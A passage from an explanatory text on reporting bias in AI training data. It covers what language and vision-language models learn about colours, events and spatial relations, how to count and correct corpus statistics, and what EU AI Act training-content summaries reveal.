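As the GPT-3 models grew, their answers agreed more and more with people's, but after a point they stopped moving closer to the counts in the text. Models in the same family generally train on the same text, so the improvement seems to come from size, not additional data. The training text must have contained enough evidence about typical colours, which the smaller models failed to use. Five worked examples about other objects don't contain the colour of a banana, yet they raised the largest PaLM's score by 28 points, so it had apparently learned many typical colours that it didn't give by default.

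Liu and colleagues suggest two less impressive explanations. Writers may state typical colours in longer passages, which counts of two- and three-word sequences miss, and larger models may remember such passages better. Or larger models may have learned how people use "most", since writers often mention green bananas but rarely claim that most bananas are green. On either explanation, the model has found better evidence in the same biased text, which is what one would want. The counts also come from books and Wikipedia rather than the models' training data, though the researchers doubt that this difference could explain scores above 80%.

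Colour is an easy case because each object needs only one fact. Events are harder because people and actions combine in so many ways. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues compared the probabilities that five models gave to sentences and to versions of them with the roles swapped. Some swapped sentences describe something impossible, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", and others something only unlikely, such as "The boy tutored the nanny".

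The models scored the right sentence higher in 93 to 98% of the pairs with an impossible event, nearly as often as people did. That fell to 74 to 84% when the event was only unlikely, compared with 95% for people. For example, four of the five models gave a higher probability to the tour guide chasing the lion than to the lion chasing the tour guide. Larger models did steadily better on the unlikely events, but the largest, MPT-30B, was still 11 points below people.

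Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one explanation. Hardly anyone writes about a laptop buying a teacher, so a model correctly learns to give that sentence a low probability. But people do write about a child telling off a head teacher, because it is unusual, and a model may learn to rate it as likely as the reverse. Another explanation is that impossible sentences break a simple rule of English, that only people and organisations buy things, and a model can learn that rule without information about how often events happen. The two explanations are compatible. Measuring how much reporting bias contributes would require counting how often the training text describes each event and its reverse.

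Some of the gap comes from the test itself, because people also found the unlikely sentences less clear-cut. But the models scored only 79% to 89% on 38 pairs that people found easy, such as one about a cop arresting a criminal. The test measures the probability a model assigns to a sentence, which depends on style as well as plausibility. A model that gives "The boy tutored the nanny" a high probability might still answer correctly if asked which sentence in the pair was more likely. A simple classifier could often separate plausible from implausible sentences using the models' internal activity.

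People who learn about something mainly from language can have similar gaps. Kauf and colleagues cite research in which blind people's beliefs about animal colours matched the patchy information in what sighted people say.

The newest model in these four studies dates from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the comparisons between model sizes remain useful. On both colour and events, larger models relied less on what people happen to mention, and the improvement was largest where the answer was a single stable fact.

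### What captions leave out

For models that learn from captioned images, the picture is worse. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues start from Grice's maxims and predict four kinds of information that people will leave out when they describe a picture:

- Position. People write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" makes the cat seem more important and raises the question of whose left is meant.
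- Time. Nobody captions a photo of a boy throwing a ball by adding that the ball will then fall.
- Number. "A group of cats" takes less effort than counting six of them, and readers seldom care about the exact number.
- Negation. There is no reason to mention that a picture of a dog and a cat contains no parrots.

To check the predictions, they searched four collections of captions for telltale words and then read 100 matches of each kind to see how many were genuine. ("Jeans under $25" isn't about position.) LAION consists of about two billion descriptions that website owners attached to their images. Crowd workers wrote the captions in COCO. The other two collections are the training data of two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. The figures are estimated percentages of captions:

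| Collection | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

For comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. The figures for position probably miss some captions, since the search covered only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". Kamath and colleagues left out "on" because it nearly always appeared in phrases like "on sale". Even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million, far more descriptions of left and right than any child hears. If models fail to learn position from LAION, the reason can't be a small absolute number of examples.

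GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA's data, and Kamath and colleagues conclude from this data that language models have a reporting bias too. GPT-4 was instructed to mention counts and positions, and it used such words more often, but many of its statements were false, such as saying "left" for something on the right. Only about half of the captions with number words involved counting. Adding model-generated captions therefore doesn't necessarily supply the missing information.

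### Larger models, more captions and more languages

The researchers then tested the models on four sets of images. In each, a model had to choose the right description, except that the models that generate text gave the number of objects directly. Annotators got everything right. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
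| Random guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP, small (ViT-B/32) | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| OpenCLIP, large (ViT-H/14) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 37.6 | 47.3 | 33.4 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
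| o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |

OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions. It did worse than random guessing on negation because it ignores the word "not". For example, it rates "a photo of an apple that is not red" as a good match for a picture of a red apple, since the caption mentions an apple and red. Its score on negation is therefore roughly 100 minus its score at recognising attributes.

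Kamath and colleagues tested whether scale would fix this by comparing 32 versions of OpenCLIP that differed in size, number of training captions (from 80 million to 2 billion) and length of training. Errors on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, fall steeply as models and data grow. Errors on position and time didn't fall at all, and errors on negation fell very slightly, staying near 87%. Only counting clearly improved, and at that rate, reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Counting was also the test on which OpenCLIP had an advantage, because the images came from its own training data.

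Meng's identity would suggest this if the captions in the larger collections come from the same sort of people as those in the smaller ones. The number of captions about position grows, but their share stays the same. Still, extrapolating a trend over several orders of magnitude is risky, as the researchers acknowledge.

The paper's title also claims more than the table supports. LLaVA's score on position rose by 24 points when the model grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters and the training data stayed the same. So a larger model can help with position, at least when it learns from data like LLaVA's, in which about one caption in 20 mentions position. But a model doesn't have to be larger to score well, since Qwen2-VL scored 98% with only 7 billion parameters.

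Adding translated captions to the training data made the small OpenCLIP model worse at position, time and counting, even though speakers of other languages may mention things that English speakers leave out. Earlier research had found that people describe different aspects of the same picture depending on their language, and that adding translated captions makes CLIP better at recognising objects. Here, the model's score fell from 31% to 27% on position, from 59% to 52% on time and from 43% to 23% on counting. It gained four points on negation but remained below chance.

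Kamath and colleagues conclude from this that speakers of all languages omit the same things, but a result from one small model can't support so broad a claim. The large drop in counting may partly reflect the English-only model's familiarity with the test images, and a model that ignores "not" in English would also ignore a translated "não". Searching the translated captions for the same words would be a more direct check.

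The closed models did much better than OpenCLIP, especially on position, where several scored above 95%. Nobody outside the companies knows what data these models were trained on, so we can't tell from the scores whether size, better captions or some other training made the difference. But the problem with position was solvable by 2024, the year of the newest closed models in the study. Negation was still hard for all of them. GPT-4o scored below chance on negation and 95% on time.

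### Asking people for what they leave out

If people omit something because nobody needs it, they should include it when asked. Kamath and colleagues had crowd workers caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three came from existing datasets, including PixMo, which Molmo's developers collected. The researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for all four kinds of information. These are the numbers of captions, out of 100, that contained each kind:

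| Kind of information | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | All four kinds requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

Counts and positions became more common under the LLaVA and PixMo instructions, which mention them. Asking for one kind of information did little to increase the others. Asking for longer captions was not enough either. When the researchers required at least 50 words under the COCO instructions, position and number became about twice as frequent, but none of the 50 captions contained negation or anything about time.

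A request raised the use of "before" and "not" from 2 captions in 100 to around 50, which is good evidence that people leave these words out by choice and not because they are hard to apply to a picture. Even captions several times as long left out the same things, which shows a limit of collecting more text without changing what people are asked to write.

It is less certain whether captions like these make a better model. The researchers couldn't afford to collect enough of them for training, so they instead trained LLaVA-1.5 further on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share that their instructions had produced. Most of the counting examples came from TallyQA, an existing set of counting questions. The model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. It reached only 50.7% when trained on the same number of examples with 6.9% about counting.

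The difference of 3.7 points is about 19 of the 507 test images, so some of it could be chance. "How many?" questions also teach counting more directly than captions that happen to mention a number. The experiment makes it plausible that better captions would help, but the model remained far below people, who made no mistakes.

### Why colour came back and position didn't

Kamath and colleagues attribute the contrast to how words combine. Black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. It can recognise a yellow banana even if captions seldom mention one, because it has seen "yellow" and "banana" often enough separately. But "before a game" and "before an exam" describe scenes with nothing visible in common, so a model can't work out the second from the first. Colour words are also far more frequent.

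This explanation works well for time but less well for position. A mug to the left of a plate and a dog to the left of a tree share a visible pattern, although it involves two objects. The researchers add that "left" and "right" are ambiguous, since "left" may mean the viewer's left or the dog's, and that captioners use "next to" instead. Both kinds of open model found "left" and "right" harder than "on" and "under".

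Their account also concerns models that take images as input. GPT-3 and PaLM recovered the colour of bananas without any pictures, so they must have learned it from text. The more important difference may be between a fact and a skill. A model can learn that bananas are yellow from a few sentences and reuse that fact whenever it is needed. The position of a mug changes from one photograph to the next, so a model can't memorise the answer and has to learn what "left of" means and apply it to each image.

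A rival explanation is that the problem comes from how CLIP is trained, not from what people write. The model has to match images to captions within a large batch. If only one image in the batch contains a mug and a plate, those two words are enough to find it, and learning "left of" doesn't improve the match. Kamath and colleagues also noticed that when captions mention position, they usually do so after naming whatever makes the image easy to pick out. Other researchers have therefore proposed adding deliberately similar wrong captions to each batch, so that the model has to use the whole sentence.

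If that explanation is right, it would account for OpenCLIP learning almost nothing from two million captions about position. A model that generates text can't skip "left" or "right" in the same way, because it has to predict the word when the caption contains it. LLaVA and Molmo, which generate text, both do better on position than OpenCLIP. But captions about position are also at least 20 times as common in their training data, so the comparison can't separate the two possible causes.

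The share of captions that mention position can't fully explain the scores, though. Molmo's data mention position less than half as often as LLaVA's, yet Molmo scores much higher. Part of the reason may be that Molmo also learned where things are from the object coordinates in its data, which ordinary captioners wouldn't write and a search for words doesn't find.

Some of the shortage of counting examples comes from the photographs themselves. When captioners gave a number, it was usually two, and Kamath and colleagues found that relatively few of the pictures showed more than two of anything. Better instructions can get captioners to count what they see, but someone would also have to take pictures of larger groups of objects, such as seven chairs.

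## Counting what a corpus contains and comparing it with the world

If a corpus is open, anyone can look for gaps in it by searching and counting, but a count means little by itself. A corpus might mention female doctors 24,000 times. To know whether that is too few, one also needs the number of mentions of male doctors and the share of real doctors who are women. A full comparison has five steps:

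1. Choose what to look for, and turn it into a phrase, pattern or label that a program can find.
2. Search the corpus.
3. Read a random sample of the hits and record what share of them are genuine.
4. Correct the count.
5. Compare the result with an outside reference, such as a census.

The correction is a single multiplication:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{hit rate} \times \text{share of hits that are genuine}.$$

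A count of pattern matches can be badly wrong if nobody reads a sample of them. Elazar and colleagues searched ten corpora for phone numbers and checked 100 matches from each by hand. They found 94 real phone numbers in the RedPajama sample but only 7 in the sample from the LAION-2B-en image captions. The search therefore overcounts by about 6% in RedPajama and by a factor of 14 in LAION, so a check on one corpus can't be reused for another. Even a corrected LAION count is rough, because 7 out of 100 is compatible with a true share from 3% to 14%.

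This correction removes false hits but doesn't add the cases that the search missed. To account for those, researchers have to divide the corrected count by the recall, which is the share of all genuine cases that the search finds. Measuring recall requires reading documents picked at random rather than by the search, and a great many of them if the cases are rare. Most published counts don't adjust for recall.

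### A worked example

Suppose researchers want to know whether a corpus under-represents female doctors (all figures are invented). They search for sentences in which "she" or "her" follows "the doctor", then for sentences with "he" or "his". In many of these sentences the pronoun refers to the patient, so they read 200 of each kind to check whom it refers to.

| | "She" or "her" | "He" or "his" |
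|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Genuine, out of 200 read | 120 (60%) | 150 (75%) |
| Corrected count | 24,000 | 75,000 |

Women make up 24,000 of the 99,000 genuine mentions, or 24.2%. If the medical register gives 45%, the representation ratio is

$$R = \frac{\text{share in the corpus}}{\text{share in the world}} = \frac{0.242}{0.45} = 0.54.$$

A ratio of 1 would mean the corpus mentions female doctors in proportion to their numbers. Without the reading, the researchers would have calculated a ratio of 0.63.

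To see how far off 0.54 might be, it is easiest to work with the odds of a woman to a man, which are 24,000 to 75,000, or 0.32. The standard error of their logarithm depends on the two checked samples:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.60}{120} + \frac{1 - 0.75}{150}} = 0.071.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which puts the odds between 0.28 and 0.37 and $R$ between 0.48 and 0.60. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from reading only 400 sentences. Reading four times as many would halve the interval, but a corpus ten times as large wouldn't narrow it.

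The interval doesn't account for some larger sources of error. If the register shows today's doctors and much of the text is decades old, the right comparison might be 35%, which would raise $R$ to 0.69. If writers tend to introduce female doctors by name, the search misses a larger share of women than of men, and $R$ comes out too low. If it misses the same share of each, the error cancels. The ratio also doesn't show at what stage the shortfall arose. Finding that out would require running the same count on the raw crawl.

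Some things aren't listed in any register. Paik and colleagues had to ask crowd workers about the colours of objects, and researchers often use a knowledge base such as Wikidata for dishes or places. But knowledge bases also have gaps. Wikidata's places with Arabic labels include a surplus of North American ones, so a corpus that matched those places would get a ratio of 1 everywhere and still be badly skewed towards North America.

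### Searching trillions of words

Scanning terabytes of text for every new question would be slow, so search tools build an index once and consult it afterwards. *What's In My Big Data?* uses an inverted index, which lists the documents in which each word occurs, like the index of a book. Some questions, such as which documents are duplicates, can't start from a word. For these, a program goes through the whole corpus and stores a short code for each text. The codes take up less memory than the texts would, but two different texts occasionally get the same code.

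Duplicates can distort raw counts. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama and LAION-2B-en are duplicates. RedPajama's most frequent document, an almost empty template for a plant name, occurs 213,900 times, so a search for botanical terms can return many copies of the same page. Many of the most common duplicates are automatic messages the crawler received in place of pages it was blocked from, and these messages are the closest thing a corpus has to a record of what it is missing.

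The choice of what to look for can matter even more. A classifier flagged toxic language in about 1% to 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus, while a word list flagged as few as 0.01%, so the two methods differ by a factor of around 100 for at least one corpus.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a faster index for exact phrases. It rests on a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow. For "the cat saw the dog", the sorted list is:

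1. cat saw the dog
2. dog
3. saw the dog
4. the cat saw the dog
5. the dog

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. To count "the", a program finds the first and last entries that begin with it (4 and 5) and gets two. It finds each one by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search. For RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens, each search takes about 40 halvings, and doubling the corpus adds one more to each search.

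The index needs 7 bytes per token. For RedPajama, it came to about 10 terabytes and took two days to build on a single machine. Counting a phrase of any length then takes less than 20 milliseconds. A table of counts for every five-token sequence in a corpus of that size would need 28 terabytes and couldn't give counts for longer phrases. The team indexed four corpora this way, 5 trillion tokens in all, and put a search page online.

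Newer tools trade some of this speed for smaller indexes or more flexible matching. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index that takes up 0.44 times the space of the text. However, retrieving a 3,000-character document takes seconds instead of milliseconds, and finding documents that contain two phrases together becomes impractical. Both indexes find only exact matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool for corpora of trillions of tokens that also finds passages with similar, extra or missing words. This should raise recall, but it also returns more false hits, so reading the matches becomes more important.

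*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a model's answer, finds the longest stretches that occur word for word in the training data, and ranks the documents that contain them. This is a quick way to find out whether the corpus covers an answer at all, but a small change in wording can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the rival on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share.

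### Labelling every page

Phrase searches work badly for broad questions, such as how much of a corpus is about farming, because no list of words covers the topic. The alternative is to have a classifier label every document.

*Organize the Web* (2025) describes two sets of 24 labels, one for a page's topic and one for its format (a tutorial, for example). The researchers drafted the categories, had Llama 3.1 405B sort samples from Common Crawl into them, and revised the definitions after reading the results. Pairing each topic with each format gives 576 combinations, so one can examine tutorials on a particular topic as well as the topic as a whole.

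*Essential-Web v1.0* applies the idea to 24 trillion tokens, labeling each document in twelve categories, including topic, format, complexity and quality. Running a large model over that much text would cost too much, so a classifier with 0.5 billion parameters wrote the labels. Its agreement with other annotators was within 3% of that of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model 64 times its size. The labels were informative enough for simple filters to pick out training sets for particular subjects. The science and engineering set gave results 24.5% better than the best existing sets drawn from the web, while the mathematics set gave results 8% worse.

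That is a good test of the labels for selecting text, but counting is harder, especially for rare categories. Suppose 1,000 pages in a million are about beekeeping, and a classifier recognises 90% of them but also labels 0.5% of all other pages as beekeeping. It labels 900 pages correctly and about 5,000 wrongly, so the raw count is nearly six times the true number and only 15% of the labelled pages are about beekeeping. The program that Deas and colleagues used to detect African American English had a similar problem. The hand check is most necessary for small groups and rare topics, because people most want to find gaps there. Agreement with a larger model can't replace it, because the two models may make the same mistakes.

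The choice of categories determines which gaps a count can reveal. *Organize the Web* puts manufacturing, mining, agriculture and utilities in a single "Industrial" topic and counts recipes as tutorials. A corpus with plenty of mining news and almost nothing on farming would look well supplied under that topic.

### What a zero count shows

When an index covers the whole corpus, a count of zero is exact, but only for the wording searched. For example, Elazar and colleagues found little or no trace of 67 out of 82 published test sets in four corpora, but their search would have missed paraphrased questions.

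Most long phrases are absent from a corpus. Liu, Min and colleagues took documents that were not in their copy of The Pile, which has 360 billion tokens. At each point in those documents, they measured how many of the immediately preceding tokens appeared together somewhere in the corpus. At about half of the points, the last seven tokens did not appear together anywhere in it. Most ordinary sentences are longer than that, so a count of zero for a whole sentence is not evidence of a gap.

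A count of zero is more informative when there is reason to expect mentions. Suppose a corpus never mentions a village, while villages of the same size in other countries average five mentions. If mentions were independent, the chance of finding none by luck would be $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. The real chance is higher because mentions cluster in practice, and one local newspaper may supply all five. But a comparison with similar places is still much better evidence than the zero alone.

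When people read a sample instead of searching the whole corpus, they can miss something that appears in it many times. If 1% of documents contained something, a person reading 300 random documents would still find no cases about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300}$). So finding none in 300 documents only suggests that the rate is below about 1%, and a corpus of a billion documents could still contain ten million cases.

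### Estimating what a sample has missed

A sample also contains some evidence about what it has missed. Suppose someone draws 200 mentions of occupations at random from a corpus. Teachers and nurses turn up dozens of times, while 18 occupations, such as glazier, turn up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which Kalai and colleagues applied to birthdays, gives the chance that the next mention will be an occupation not seen so far:

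$$\frac{\text{occupations seen once}}{\text{all observations}} = \frac{18}{200} = 9\%.$$

This works because any of the 200 mentions can be treated as the new one and compared with the other 199. Only the 18 whose occupation occurs once would be new to someone who had read all the others, so the 201st mention should have about an 18 in 200 chance of naming a new occupation.

The 9% is a share of mentions, and the formula can't show whether it covers ten unseen occupations or a thousand. The estimate also assumes independent draws. If a corpus holds two copies of every page, a full count finds nothing that occurs only once, so the estimate falls to zero however much is missing. This is a practical problem, because half of RedPajama's documents are duplicates. Misspellings raise the estimate, because "glazer" for "glazier" gets counted as a new occupation.

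A more basic limit of Good–Turing is that it predicts only what more text from the same source would contain. If writers never describe looking after a sick parent full time as an occupation, the chance that the next mention will be such a carer is zero, so these carers add nothing to the 9%. A larger sample would bring in the missing glaziers and push the estimate towards zero, but the carers would still be absent. In terms of the formula for expected mentions, the method can detect things with a low reporting rate but not things with a reporting rate of zero.

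Finding what a corpus leaves out requires a list compiled independently of the text, such as a labour survey that asks people how they spend their day. Researchers used the register of antidepressant trials in this way to detect publication bias. Without such a list, researchers have to think of a missing item before they can search for it, and they may not think of things that people leave unwritten because they seem obvious.

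### Documentation of closed corpora

With a closed corpus, outsiders depend on what the company publishes. Researchers have proposed standard forms for documenting datasets, including "datasheets" and "data statements". Elazar and colleagues point out that many of the questions on these forms, such as whether each item has a label or who the annotators were, suit small labelled datasets. For a large crawl, they prefer automatic statistics on the whole corpus.

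Companies publish much less about their training data. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) provides a short paragraph listing information from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* adds synthetic data to the list and gives the size as "trillions of tokens". Readers cannot tell from either description whether the corpus contains any text from Africa.

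### The European Union's training-content summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

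The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that providers fill in. One of its stated aims is to help companies that build on a model to assess the diversity of its data. These are the parts that bear on gaps:

| Item | What the provider must give |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
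| Public datasets | Names of the large ones |
| The provider's own crawling | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content (less for small firms) |
| Languages | A description, with a focus on official EU languages |
| Regions and demographic groups | A description, if the information is readily available and relevant |
| Mix of sources | Nothing |

The Commission left out the data mix to protect trade secrets, so even a perfectly completed form would not give the numerator of a representation ratio. The size bands are too broad to help. Maynard, who collected early filings for *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, notes that SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, falls in the same band as the largest commercial models.

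OpenAI filled in the form with its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, without specifying which crawls. It describes the text as "multilingual, with strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of official EU languages. The form calls for a list of domain names, but OpenAI instead gives kinds of site, such as research repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals".

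OpenAI also says that it generates synthetic data for domains, languages, tasks and formats in which specialised data is "comparatively scarce". It has therefore identified some gaps in its corpus and tried to fill them, but it doesn't name any in the summary.

Other providers are similarly vague. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) devised a grading scheme with 242 criteria, but they could find only five summaries in January 2026. By August, the AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group in Dublin, had found 39. The lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had listed the websites it crawled and that most of those using Common Crawl didn't give the version. The AI Office sent formal requests in late August to more than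 30 companies that had published no summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The lab's list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, plus 46 models that should have one but apparently don't. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and most of the other big commercial models get similar grades. The grades mainly reflect whether copyright holders and others can use a summary to enforce their rights, so a summary with a good grade may still not reveal gaps in the training data.

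For version 1.5 of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) gives a size of 17 trillion tokens and mentions web documents in over 1,000 languages. *Apertus*, the research paper on the earlier version, is more useful here because it states that about 40% of the training data is not in English. Gaps in the Apertus data are easy to find because the data are open and anyone can count what they contain.

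The summaries can currently reveal only the crudest omissions, such as a model trained without any audio or without text after a certain date. A full list of crawled domains would be the biggest improvement within the existing rules. Outsiders could check which countries' newspapers are on it and sample pages from each site. The list would still leave out the smallest sites, and it would cover only the provider's own crawling, so text from Common Crawl would remain hidden.

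Companies could disclose much more without publishing their text. They could report the share of tokens by language, country and year, or let outsiders send short phrases to an index and get back only the counts. Somebody would also have to read a sample of the hits to estimate the error rate, because a rate borrowed from another corpus can be very wrong, as it was for the phone numbers. The company would have to release a few hundred sentences for each question or do the reading itself.

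## Recovering what a text takes for granted

Counting how often texts state a fact can't uncover one that every writer leaves out, but writers still rely on such facts in their sentences. For example, someone who complains that both her legs hurt also reveals that she has two legs.

### Sentences that give an assumption away

Gordon and Van Durme, whose counts showed how poorly mentions track the world, suggest looking for four kinds of sentence instead:

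| Kind of sentence | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "Both my legs hurt." | People normally have two legs |
| Disappointed expectation | "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break." | A dropped glass often breaks |
| Implicit denial | "The tree had no branches." | Trees usually have branches |
| Reference to an individual | "the man I met yesterday" | People meet men |

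A presupposition is something a speaker treats as already agreed. Linguists detect one by negating the sentence, since whatever the negated sentence still implies is probably presupposed. *Measuring Bias and Agreement in Large Language Model Presupposition Judgments* (Atwell, Simons and Alikhani, 2025) gives the example "Sally left the house", which implies that Sally was in the house and that she went out. "Sally did not leave the house" does not imply that she went out, but it still implies that she was in the house.

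In the second example, "but" blocks a conclusion that the speaker expects the listener to draw. An implicit denial relies on Grice's maxims, since nobody would mention that a tree has no branches if most trees had none. Some denials support only a weak conclusion. For example, "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests that pencils aren't always blue, but doesn't indicate what colour they usually are.

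A fact that a writer mentions only to identify someone or something doesn't have to be newsworthy. This reduces reporting bias but doesn't remove it. Planes "that crashed" still appear in text much more often than planes "that landed".

### Rules from "but" and "hoping to"

Gordon and Schubert (2011), in *Discovering Commonsense Entailment Rules Implicit in Sentences*, derived if–then rules from sentences that imply an expectation. Their program searched parsed text for eight patterns built around phrases like "but didn't" and "hoping to". Given a sentence about a ship that ran out its guns but didn't fire, it reversed the outcome to get the rule that a ship that runs out its guns may fire.

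Reversal is sometimes wrong, because "but" can contrast something good with something bad. "He is very clever but eccentric" doesn't imply that clever men are rarely eccentric. The program looked up both adjectives in a list of positive and negative words, and did not reverse the conclusion if one was positive and the other negative.

Two judges rated 100 rules taken from personal stories on blogs, using a scale from 1 (the rule is a clear, plausible and useful general claim) to 5 (it is not). Their average ratings were 1.84 and 2.45, and their ratings correlated at only 0.55. Both gave a rating of 1 to the rule that someone who texts a man may get a reply. One of the bad rules was that a girl who sits down in a common room may hope to avoid pointless conversations. That rule depends on what happened earlier in the story it was taken from.

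The method recovers what writers expect, and those expectations may be false. From "She was poor but proud", the program derived the rule that a poor woman may not be proud. This rule is useful for identifying a writer's prejudices, but it doesn't belong in a database of facts about women.

### How often people sleep

The same researchers then looked for the frequency of everyday events. Gordon and Schubert, in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies* (2012), searched newspapers, books, blogs and Wikipedia for three kinds of evidence:

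- Complaints about a gap, such as "Bob hasn't slept in two days". These suggest that people normally do the thing at least daily.
- Reports of the last or next time. Someone who showers every day wouldn't say "I took a shower last year", so this wording suggests that the event happens about once a year or less.
- Stated frequencies, such as "every week". Writers often use these for something surprising, like almost daily clashes between students and security forces. Phrases like "our weekly meeting" are a better guide, because they presuppose the frequency.

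The program sorted the evidence into five frequencies, from hourly to yearly. Suppose, using invented counts, that it finds 3 complaints about going hours without sleep, 90 about going days and 40 about going weeks. It starts with hours and moves to the next longer period if that period has at least two-thirds as many complaints as the current one. It therefore moves to days but not to weeks, and infers that people sleep daily.

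It did this for each kind of evidence and kept the two results with the most support. If they were far apart, it chose the more frequent one, because people exaggerate how long they have gone without sleep. If they were close, it chose the less frequent one.

Two judges rated 200 of the resulting claims, such as that people who drive taxis regularly do so daily or several times a week. On a scale from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree), their average ratings were 2.45 and 2.46, about halfway between leaning towards agreement and being unsure. Claims that labelled every event "daily" did worse, averaging 3.06 and 3.51. Part of the program's advantage may come from an earlier step that removed events that don't happen regularly, since the "daily" claims still included them. The judges thought about 30 of 100 events removed in that step could reasonably count as regular.

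These ratings show whether a claim seems reasonable to two people, not how often the event happens. A survey in which people record what they do each day would be a better standard.

### When silence is evidence

Most sentences about a pencil omit its colour and contain no "but" or "no", and that omission is informative too. Suppose, using invented figures, that a corpus describes 1,000 pencils, 90% of them yellow, and that writers mention the colour of 2% of the yellow pencils and 50% of the others.

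| | Yellow | Other colours | Share that are yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pencils | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Colour mentioned | 18 | 50 | 26% |
| Colour not mentioned | 882 | 50 | 95% |

Yellow is even more common among pencils without a stated colour than among pencils overall. By the earlier formula for girls described without a racial label, the odds of yellow rise from 9 to $9 \times 0.98 / 0.50$, or about 17.6, when the colour isn't stated. Someone who counted only the stated colours would wrongly conclude that yellow pencils are a minority.

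Silence is good evidence only if writers would often have mentioned the alternative. If they mentioned the colour of just 5% of non-yellow pencils, yellow pencils would make up 90.3% of those whose colour goes unmentioned, compared with 90% of all pencils.

This formula requires knowing the mention rates. The corpus contains 18 yellow pencils, 50 of other colours and 932 without a stated colour. As with the failed cakes, different facts could produce the same text. These counts would also arise if half of all pencils were yellow and writers mentioned the colour of 3.6% of the yellow ones and 10% of the others. Two independent counts are not enough to determine three unknowns (the share of yellow pencils and the two mention rates).

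One more piece of information is enough. Sales figures would give the share of yellow pencils. Captioned photographs would give the mention rates, and even the ratio between the two rates would be enough. For everyday actions such as blinking, Gordon and Van Durme suggest estimating frequency by asking crowd workers or by counting the actions in video samples.

A theory of how speakers choose their words can also supply the missing information, but the answer then depends on the theory. Suppose we use the Rational Speech Act model and assume that both kinds of colour take equal effort to mention. The pencil counts then imply that 78% of pencils are yellow if the speakers' strictness $\alpha$ is 2, and 59% if it is 4.

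### Learning rules from what reporters omit

Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues, in *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions* (2011), built a system around such a theory. In their simplest example, they collected 41 news stories about hijacked ships and noted whether each gave the country of the ship's owner, the country whose flag it flew, or both. Sixteen stories gave both, and the countries differed in 14 of them. Anyone who learned only from these 16 stories would conclude that a ship's owner and flag are usually from different countries.

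But reporters have more reason to give both countries when they differ. If the other 25 stories gave only one country because the two matched, then owner and flag matched in 27 of the 41 cases (66%), compared with 2 of the 16 that gave both.

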